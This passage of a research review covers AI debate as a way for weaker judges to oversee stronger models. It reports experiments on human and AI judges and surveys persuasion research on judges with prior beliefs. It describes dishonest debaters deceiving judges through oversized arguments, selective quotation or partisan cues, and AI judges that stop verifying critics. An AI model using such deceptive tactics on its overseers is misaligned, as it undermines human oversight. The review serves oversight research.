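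Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They worked mostly among themselves, looking for failures and repairing the rules, instead of comparing the accuracy of large groups of judges. Their results are therefore more useful for identifying dishonest tactics than for measuring how often debate succeeds. They did not solve one tactic, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so large that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. Michael and colleagues later watched for this problem in debates about stories and did not find it to be significant. A dispute about a story usually depends on a few passages, so their result is weak evidence that the problem would be minor in debates about physics.

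### Two experiments that found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories from QuALITY but let the judges see them for 90 seconds. For each answer, one of 14 experienced writers wrote an argument of up to 500 characters, picked one to three short quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose that answer. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments.

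Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the 91 respondents said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

In this experiment the two writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. The researchers suspected that this was the problem, and in a second experiment they added a round of counter-arguments (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). Thirty-two people took part in a pilot, and the half who did better became the judges in the main experiment. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

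| What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |

Judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, but the difference could easily be chance. It disappeared when the researchers changed the incentives so that judges benefited from answering only if they were at least 75 percent sure. Judges were then right on 83 percent of the questions they answered, with or without arguments.

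The arguments probably added little because the judges did not need them. The judges had the story in front of them and could use the quotations to find the relevant passages. In the one-turn experiment, clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the text. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since two people who graded a sample of the arguments gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10. These results suggest that arguments add little for a judge who can check the source, but they do not show what happens when the debaters are the judge's only source.

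### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues did not give judges the story but let them take as much time as they wanted. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: 12 students from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a student with years of experience in Jewish legal argument. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. People also judged another 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, argued.

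Khan and colleagues then used only AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly later model. For each argument, they generated 16 versions and used the most persuasive one. Their 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The models all date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's.

| Experiment | Judge | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
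| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

With good debaters, human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. Khan and colleagues' result is firmer than Michael and colleagues'. In the latter study, the difference between human debates and human consultancies was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added the consultancies partway through data collection, so the two conditions had slightly different participants.

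The improvement over having no help is larger but harder to measure. Michael and colleagues did not test unaided judges, but they asked judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91 percent of debates it was between 45 and 55 percent. Without help, those judges would presumably have done little better than chance. The 60 percent that Khan and colleagues report for unaided judges comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because a judge could not answer the same question twice. The gain of 28 points is therefore approximate.

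Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge who had read the whole story would answer only about 92.5 percent of the questions correctly, because some questions are ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer. Their judges came within 8.5 percentage points of that after seeing, on average, 3.5 percent of the text.

Debate did not help judges when the debaters were GPT-4. The model supplied less than half as many quotations as people did, and in debates 35 percent of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for human debaters. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were wrong 40 percent of the time if the consultant was human and 13 percent if it was GPT-4. Judges were wrong more often, 26 percent of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. These results fit Irving and Askell's warning that an experiment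 reveals little unless the debaters are skilled.

Both teams also reviewed the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues concluded that the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67 percent of these errors, and that a judge misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence contributed to 25 percent. In the human debates, the corresponding figures were 46 and 38 percent, but these are based on only about two dozen debates. If the honest side's mistakes are the main obstacle, better debaters should make judges more accurate. But better debaters are also better at defending the wrong answer, so their effect on accuracy had to be tested separately.

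### Whether more persuasive debaters help

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 AI debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection for persuasiveness. An AI judge decided the debates. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 depends on the difference between their ratings:

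chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400</sup>)

When each used the best of 16 arguments, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. A 201-point difference means the stronger debater should win about 76 percent of the time.

The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the wrong one. Debaters generally did better with the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selection helped them more when they were wrong.

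A plausible explanation is that debaters become more persuasive in this setting partly by quoting better. The stronger debaters used more and longer marked quotations. Better quoting helps the honest side more because the story supports that side, and because in debate, unlike in consultancy, an opponent can point out what a dishonest debater leaves out.

The evidence from human judges is thinner. In a smaller experiment with 519 verdicts, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker models. Accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, where it ranged from 86 to 92 percent. People judged about equally well with both weaker models, even though ratings based on AI judges put the two models 139 points apart. People and AI models apparently differ in what persuades them, so ratings from an AI judge are an imperfect guide to how people will respond.

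There are other reasons for caution. The developers had trained these models to be honest, and some debaters conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Selecting the best of 16 arguments also puts much less pressure on a debater than training does.

### When nothing is hidden

A story experiment measures the combined effect of giving the judge missing evidence and any help the debaters provide in reasoning about it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by running debates on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The judges were all AI models that are now old, and they were either as strong as the debaters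 or weaker.

With a hidden article, debate made three of the four judges more accurate than answering alone. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. With nothing hidden, the benefit mostly disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate on the text questions (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
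- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the model behind the debaters, did worse too.

Debate did beat consultancy on the questions where the judge could see all the evidence. But Kenton and colleagues point out that a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half of the time is easy to beat. To be worth using, debate must also make judges more accurate than they are without help, which is a harder test.

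They also tested what happens when the stronger model chooses which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent, judges were much more likely to reject a wrong answer and slightly less likely to accept a right one. This is probably a good trade for training, since rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them.

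Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) that debate with recent models can do more than pass on hidden evidence, which the results above suggested was mainly what it did. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed solution. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, which was free to agree, then said whether the solution was right and why. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

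The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each kind of solution, right and wrong, they calculated

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and averaged the two. For wrong solutions, *P* is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and *R* is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Suppose 70 percent of the solutions are right and the judge accepts everything. Accuracy is 70 percent, which sounds respectable. But *F*₁ is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.41.

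Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In one of those three, the gain was about 7 points under a simpler prompt. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more of the wrong solutions.

Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking when a critic was present. One such judge did its own verification in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In all five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether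 either would be enough alone.

Elasky and colleagues do not extend their explanation to debates in which researchers assign the sides, but it seems to fit those debates too. Hiding the story from the judge guarantees that the debaters, who have read it, know better than the judge which answer is right. It also helps the judge check their arguments, because a marked quotation is easy to verify. When nothing is hidden, the debaters have to be better than the judge at the task itself, and in 2024 their advantage was often too small.

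All the judges in these two studies were AI models. Human judges may gain more from debate, as Carro and colleagues found when non-experts judged scientific debates that involved no hidden text.

### Which parts of the design help

A judge who cannot see the evidence depends on the debaters for information, which is useful only if the judge can tell whose to believe. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with only arguments and most accurate with only quotations. Arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer, who could use them to explain away awkward passages. Parrish and colleagues likewise found that quotations helped human judges and arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

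When one candidate in a televised debate claims that the other voted to cut pensions and the other denies it, no marked extract from the record appears on the screen. A marked quotation can settle such a dispute. American viewers' difficulty with contested facts in 2012 may therefore have come partly from the format, and AI debate can avoid it wherever there is a trusted source to quote. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such cases. They suggest that debates about physics could use experimental data in place of quotations, and that debates about mathematics may need simulators. It is less clear what a debater could quote on a question of policy or ethics, or when its knowledge comes from patterns in millions of examples.

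The length of a debate seems to matter less than one might expect. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one without a significant effect. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and got the best results from AI judges after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals changed almost no verdicts where debate had helped.

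But these judges were all AIs, and people may need longer debates. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Nobody seems to have tested the number of rounds on human judges who cannot see the text. Khan and colleagues did test letting human judges question the debaters, and found no difference in accuracy. A televised debate is long enough by any of these standards, but it divides its time among many subjects.

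An opponent could help the judge by presenting the other side or by replying to the first debater. The self-play study separates these two effects with a "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants, no replies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

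Most of the improvement comes from hearing both sides. Replies add a few points at most, on the harder questions. But the prospect of a reply may discourage false claims, even when the reply itself adds little. Michael and colleagues suspect this happened in their debates, where the opponent could always answer in another round. The writers in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues had only one turn, so they did not have to expect a reply.

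Candidates in televised debates face an opponent who replies, but they can ignore the reply and talk about something else, a freedom that Barnes and colleagues found very damaging. Televised debates mainly lack evidence that viewers can check on the spot and rules that keep both sides on one disputed point. Debaters also have less to tell voters who are already well informed, as in most of the elections that Le Pennec and Pons studied. Weak effects of televised debates are therefore a poor guide to debates in which opponents reply, the judge can check the evidence, and rules keep both sides on the point.

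### Judges who had no opinion to change

Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories so that judges could not know the answer in advance. This makes the measured gain easy to interpret, but it also means that the judges had almost no prior beliefs to overcome. In 97 percent of the debates, the judge's starting probability lay between 35 and 65 percent. The researchers say that they did not test debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias. In the voter formula, *β* was near zero, so we cannot learn from this experiment how much weight a judge would give to a firmly held *β*.

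Judges' false intuitions may explain some of their wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues judged that in 29 percent of the human debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. That is only about seven debates, and Khan and colleagues blamed intuition for only 5 percent of their judges' errors in debates. But these intuitions were about characters the judge had never heard of an hour earlier. A judge who has held a mistaken view about vaccines for ten years may be much harder to persuade, even when shown the decisive quotation.

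## Cognitive consistency: how prior beliefs filter a debate

People who hold an opinion tend to accept what fits it and discount what does not. Psychologists call this cognitive consistency, and researchers have used it since the first televised presidential debates in 1960 to explain why debates change so few minds. If the effect is as strong as some researchers have thought, a judge who starts an AI debate believing the wrong answer will probably still believe it at the end, however good the honest debater is. Experiments on persuasion suggest a weaker effect. People with firm opinions think poorly of opposing arguments, but on average those arguments still move them a little in the intended direction.

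### Cognitive consistency and related effects

Lanoue and Domin (2013), in *Teaching the Presidential Debates*, trace the idea to the psychologist Leon Festinger. According to his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), information that contradicts our views makes us uneasy, and we try to get rid of the unease. We can treat the information as unimportant, give more weight to whatever supports our views, or, least commonly, change our minds. A Democrat who hears a Republican make a good case for a tax cut might decide that health care matters more than taxes.

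Researchers use three narrower terms for things that cognitive consistency might cause, and each needs a different measurement:

- **Selective exposure** means choosing what to read or watch so as to avoid disagreement. Researchers measure it by recording people's choices. A debate largely prevents it, since anyone who tunes in for one candidate has to hear the other as well. The judge of an AI debate also has to read both sides.
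- **Biased assimilation** means rating the same evidence as stronger when it supports one's own side. Researchers measure it by asking for ratings.
- **Belief polarization** means that people on opposite sides end up further apart after seeing the same evidence. To detect it, researchers have to measure what people believe, as well as what they think of the evidence.

Political scientists also describe *backlash*, in which evidence against an opinion makes a person hold it more firmly. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating biased assimilation as proof of polarization or backlash, even though a person can call an argument weak and still become less sure of her own view.

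### Viewers who name their own candidate the winner

The use of cognitive consistency in debate research rests mainly on the finding that viewers with a favourite usually say their favourite won. According to Lanoue and Domin, Lang and Lang (1962) found that people who had supported John F. Kennedy before his debates with Richard Nixon were far more likely than Nixon's supporters to call Kennedy the winner. Katz and Feldman (1962) found the same pattern in their summary of research on those debates. Sigelman and Sigelman (1984) reported it for the 1980 debate between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, and Holbrook (1996) still described it as a strong tendency.

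The finding is solid, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that prior beliefs filter what viewers take in, because "Who won?" has no correct answer. A viewer may take the question to mean "Whose answers did you agree with?", or may answer simply to support her side. She may also have chosen her candidate partly because he argues well.

Viewers can favor their own candidate and still notice what happens on stage. Suppose that 90 percent of one candidate's supporters name him the winner, but only 60 percent of the other's supporters name theirs. Most viewers on each side have picked their own candidate, but the second group has clearly noticed something in the debate. Lanoue and Domin themselves say that some performances are compelling enough to do more than reinforce existing views, at least for a while. They describe a consensus that debates move opinion by three or four points at most,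 which is more than Le Pennec and Pons found and enough to decide a close race.

The 1980 debate, held only a week before the election, may have been one of those that mattered. *One That Made a Difference* (Lanoue, 1992) treats it as an exception to the usual pattern and uses viewers' political knowledge to explain who was open to persuasion.

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people who pay moderate attention to politics are the easiest to persuade, because those who pay little attention rarely receive political messages and those who pay a lot know enough to resist them. But everyone who watches a debate has received the message, so his theory suggests that the viewers who know least should change their opinions most. The formula of Bidwell and colleagues also implies this.

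An expert judge can catch more errors, but an expert who is mistaken can also come up with more arguments against the honest debater.

### Facts that the candidates dispute

We can learn more about judges from questions with correct answers than from questions about who won. In *All Knowledge Isn't Created Equal*, Gottfried, Hardy and colleagues (2014) examined what viewers learned from the 2012 debates between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. They separated accurate information that nobody challenged during the debate from information that one candidate presented and the other contested.

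Viewers learned uncontested facts at a higher rate than contested ones. Their learning of contested facts depended "more often than not", though not always, on which candidate they preferred. The researchers considered this consistent with confirmation bias.

Suppose Romney gives a correct figure for unemployment and Obama disputes it. If preference guides learning, Romney's supporters will tend to learn the figure and Obama's supporters will not. Romney's supporters will then answer a question about it correctly, but perhaps only because it suited them, and they might have accepted a false figure from Romney just as readily.

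A companion study by Gottfried, Hardy and colleagues similarly found that people who used social media while watching the debates learned less from them as a result, and that the differences in learning were largely confined to facts favourable to the viewer's own candidate. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the surveys sampled 1,233 people after the second debate, 1,248 after the third and 1,216 after the election. Each survey sampled different people, so the surveys could not track any one person's learning.

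This research is especially relevant to AI debate because the claims that decide an AI debate are disputed by design. Debaters who accept a fact and agree about what it implies have no disagreement about it for the judge to settle. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, a disputed objection also becomes the subject of the next round. The verdict therefore depends on the kind of information that viewers in 2012 found hardest to learn. A dishonest debater can also turn an accepted fact into a disputed one just by denying it.

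Marked quotations should help judges learn contested facts faster than television viewers did. But they may not stop judges from learning mainly the facts they like, since a judge can confirm that a quotation is genuine and still read it the way he expected to. Experimenters could test this by quizzing judges separately on claims both debaters accepted and claims one debater denied, then comparing judges who began on different sides.

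### The argument that debates only reinforce

The pessimistic view of political debates, applied to judges, would rule out AI debate wherever judges have strong opinions. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Most viewers already prefer one candidate when the debate starts.
2. Afterwards, most of these viewers say that their own candidate won.
3. So viewers judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion.
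4. A person who judges arguments in this way takes in what supports her side and rejects the rest.
5. So a debate either strengthens her opinion or leaves it where it was.

The observations about viewers' preferences and their choice of winner are well supported. The inference that viewers judge arguments by their conclusions is weaker, because viewers could be responding to both the conclusion and the quality of the argument. We think the main mistake is assuming that people reject whatever they rate poorly. If a viewer can dislike an argument and still learn from it, debates can inform people even when nearly everyone says their own candidate won.

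### Two viewers who disagree before and after

Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief, shows how this can happen. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × *L*

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one viewer gives a claim a 20 percent probability and another gives it 80 percent. Both then see evidence they consider three times likelier if the claim is true.

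| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Believer | 80% | 4 | 12 | 92% |

Both viewers have moved toward the claim, the sceptic by more percentage points. But if asked whether the claim is true, the sceptic would still say no and the believer would still say yes. An observer who recorded only those answers would conclude that the evidence had done nothing, except perhaps reinforce the believer's view. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the sceptic's confidence in the claim to 69 percent and change her answer to yes.

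The same example can produce biased assimilation. Suppose the evidence is a speaker's statement that the claim is true. Both viewers think there is a 50 percent chance that he is reliable and says only what is true, and a 50 percent chance that he is guessing. If he is guessing, he would assert the claim half of the time whether or not it was true. The chance of hearing the statement is then 75 percent if the claim is true and 25 percent if it is false, which gives the same ratio of three. The viewers therefore end up at 43 and 92 percent again. But the believer's confidence that the speaker is reliable rises from 50 to 62 percent, while the sceptic's falls to 29 percent.

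So two people can begin with equal trust in a speaker, follow the same rule and shift their beliefs in the same direction, and still disagree about how good the speaker was. The sceptic's lower rating does not mean the sceptic learned nothing. But because the two now trust the speaker differently, a statement from the speaker on an unrelated matter will have a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 for the believer and only 1.8 for the sceptic.

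Viewers' beliefs can move apart when some of them distrust the speaker from the start. Suppose the sceptic thinks the speaker would make the claim whether it was true or false. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so she stays at 20 percent while the believer rises to 92. If she thinks he is three times as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, she falls to about 8 percent. This backlash involves no error in reasoning, though she may have misjudged the speaker.

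Judges of AI debates should have less reason for this distrust, because the two debaters can be copies of the same model and neither belongs to a party. But a judge who is sure of the wrong answer may lose trust in the honest debater as soon as that debater contradicts him. An honest debater might do well to start with points the judge can check, to earn some trust before making the claim the judge is inclined to reject.

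### What happened when experimenters added a comparison group

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view comes from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method, criticisms and replies. They rated the studies and the change in their own views on scales from −8 to 8.

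Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated this procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got much the same results. The table shows how convincing participants rated each study, on average.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
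| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Biased assimilation is therefore real and easy to reproduce. The students also reported that their attitudes had polarized. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

After seeing only the results, both groups of students in 1979 said they had moved toward whichever conclusion they had just read. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and criticisms, which gave each side reasons to dismiss the study it disliked. If the criticisms drove them apart, that would be worrying for AI debate, which consists largely of criticism. However, the online participants in 2014 reported moving apart after seeing only the results, so the criticisms may not have been responsible.

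The larger problem is that the polarization may not have happened. The students reported how their own views had changed, and people are poor at judging this. Guess and Coppock say that no replication comparing people's answers before and after had found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) likewise found substantial biased assimilation, and polarization in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. These results are compatible, because a few people can polarize without affecting the average.

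The 1979 experiment also lacked a comparison group, since every student saw one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read two studies for deterrence, two against, one of each, or combinations that included inconclusive studies. They measured beliefs and attitudes on seven-point scales. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected number of participants as 686.

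People who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it more than people who read two against it, by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Both groups moved more in response to the studies that went against their own side. This may be partly because someone already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

The group that read one study of each kind is the closest to the audience of a debate. Compared with people who read two inconclusive studies, its members believed somewhat more in deterrence, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. Only the difference for opponents is statistically significant, but polarization would have required opponents to believe less in deterrence. The group's ratings of the evidence, shown in the table above, strongly favored their own views, but supporters' and opponents' beliefs did not move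 apart.

Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents between the two extreme conditions. A person can accept that executions deter murder and still oppose them on moral grounds, just as a voter can concede an argument and still support the same candidate. The judge in an AI debate usually decides what is true, so the results on belief are a better guide to AI debate than the results on attitudes.

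### Opposed groups that move in parallel

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. In the other, run shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, about two thirds of 2,122 people saw graphs about gun laws and gun violence, and the rest saw none. The videos changed opinions considerably, but the graphs barely changed them. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages cannot rule out backlash in some individuals, but it did not show up even among people with the most extreme views.

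Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many such experiments that opposed groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, so their views move in parallel without converging. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among 860 online workers, support rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and 0.54 points for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it rose by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 points for Democrats, although the rise for Democrats could be due to chance.

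In this example the lines are not very parallel, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock acknowledges that the strong form of his hypothesis, in which everyone responds identically, is false, and defends a weaker form, in which information does not push groups in opposite directions. Ten days later, more than half of the effect remained among the online workers. In Ghana, by contrast, the effect of the debates had disappeared in the sample as a whole after two days.

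Coppock makes an exception for group cues, meaning messages about which groups support a position. If Republicans in Congress endorse a bill, Republican voters usually like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Viewers of a televised debate know each candidate's party, so they receive group cues along with the arguments. This may explain why reinforcement seems stronger among debate viewers than in persuasion experiments. Designers of AI debates can leave such cues out, but a debater that has learned to win could reintroduce them, for instance by mentioning that a certain politician rejects the opposing answer.

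Hostility may be another exception. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked people which political issue they cared about most and had GPT-3, an early large language model, write arguments against their position. They found credible evidence of polarization, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. The choice of issue also matters, because most earlier experiments used issues that participants had not chosen. Judges of AI debates may well hold deep convictions about some questions, but designers can forbid insults, which are easy to recognise.

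Guess and Coppock also question their own results because people who read dry summaries of research may want to be accurate, whereas people in a real argument want to win. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) calls these motives accuracy goals and partisan goals. This difference makes the experiments less realistic for political scientists but more relevant to AI debate, because a judge who reads a transcript alone and earns a bonus for the right answer is much more like these participants than like a voter on debate night.

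### How prior belief affects the rating of an argument

The judge in an AI debate, however, has to decide which of two cases is better, not just shift their opinion slightly. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) ran three experiments on how much people's beliefs influence this kind of assessment, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants said how much they believed political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", then rated short arguments about these claims. Good arguments gave strong evidence, and bad ones relied on circular reasoning, tradition or the word of a famous person.

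People rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was about three times as large. In the second experiment, it made no difference whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments. This is reassuring for AI debate experiments, which often record the judge's belief at the start. Lanoue and Domin warned that students who take a public stand before a debate may become harder to persuade, but a private answer on a form does not seem to have that effect.

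Some of the bad arguments contradicted themselves. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a statement for the conclusion, a statement against it, and another statement for it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order. In the third experiment that Hedrih describes, left-leaning and right-leaning participants still preferred the version that matched their politics.

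Whether belief or argument quality affects ratings more depends on how far apart the beliefs are and how bad the bad arguments are. In a follow-up study of how well people remember such arguments, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) had 112 people rate good and self-contradictory arguments from 1 to 6. A good argument scored 0.68 points more than a self-contradictory one. Each step on a seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, or 1.2 points from one end to the other.

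These figures allow a rough calculation for a judge who starts out wrong. Let *b* be the strength of the mistaken belief, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (certain). The honest argument is then *b* steps below neutral in the judge's opinion and the dishonest one is *b* steps above it. If the honest argument is good and the dishonest one contradicts itself, the honest side's advantage is

0.68 − 0.40*b*

A judge with a mild mistaken belief (*b* = 1) would prefer the honest argument by 0.28 points. One who is certain (*b* = 3) would prefer the dishonest argument by 0.52 points, even though it contradicts itself. The preference reverses at about *b* = 1.7. But a skilled dishonest debater will not contradict itself, and if its argument looks as good as the honest one, the honest argument loses its 0.68-point advantage and even a slight mistaken belief is enough to make the judge prefer the dishonest argument.

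There are two reasons to think a real debate would go better than this. The participants saw only one argument on each topic, so nobody pointed out the contradictions to them. Also, although beliefs shifted the ratings, the gap between good and self-contradictory arguments was about the same whatever the participant believed. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, similarly found that beliefs affected how readily people rejected arguments, but did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones. Judges whose opinions shift their ratings can apparently still tell good arguments from bad, as the honest debater needs them to.

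Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues add that the influence of belief can be rational, because a Bayesian should also find an argument less convincing when its conclusion is unlikely. That is fair, but a judge whose belief is wrong will still tend to find arguments for the right answer less convincing.

### A judge who starts out wrong

The accounts discussed above differ in how they predict a debate would affect a judge who, before it begins, gives the correct answer a probability of 20 percent.

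| Account | Belief after the debate | What more evidence does |
|---|---|---|
| Debates only reinforce | At or below 20% | Nothing, or makes him surer of the wrong answer |
| Opposed groups move in parallel | Above 20%, if the honest side has the better evidence | Brings him closer to the correct answer |
| Belief counts more than argument quality | Depends on how strongly he holds his view and how good the dishonest argument is | Helps if it makes the difference in quality obvious |
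| Trust in the speakers differs | Above 20% if he trusts the honest debater, possibly below it if he does not | Helps only if he trusts it or can check it |

The evidence on belief change favours parallel movement, at least for civil arguments without party labels. But moving in the right direction does not guarantee the right verdict. The dishonest debater presents evidence too. If *L*<sub>h</sub> is the strength of the honest side's case in the judge's eyes and *L*<sub>d</sub> the strength of the dishonest side's, then

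odds after = odds before × *L*<sub>h</sub> / *L*<sub>d</sub>

The judge who begins at 20 percent has odds of 0.25, so he will choose the correct answer only if the honest case seems more than four times as strong as the dishonest one. A judge who begins at 5 percent needs it to seem more than 19 times as strong. Coppock describes effects that are typically about five percentage points, which would leave both judges with the wrong answer. A debate is a more intensive treatment than a newspaper article, but it would have to be much more persuasive to correct a judge who is nearly certain.

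Experimenters can test these accounts on judges who start out favouring the wrong answer. If debates only reinforce prior beliefs, the probability these judges give to the correct answer should stay the same or fall, and extra rounds of sound evidence should make no difference. If people's beliefs move in parallel, that probability should rise even when the judges' verdicts do not change, and each new independent point for the honest side should raise more of them above 50 percent.

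## AI debates judged by people with prior beliefs

The judges of debates about short stories had no prior opinion about the answers, so those experiments could not show what happens when a judge starts out convinced of the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues left confirmation bias out of their study of 369 judges because they thought it was difficult to manipulate through text alone. Three other teams found ways to study prior beliefs. Rahman and colleagues screened members of the public for their views on COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar science and sorted them by their answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that an AI model was usually right, which gave them a prior belief about the AI itself.

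Only the first two teams ran full debates. In both experiments, judges who started out wrong changed their minds fairly often, and more often than judges who started out right. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that debates only reinforce what people already think.

### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients.

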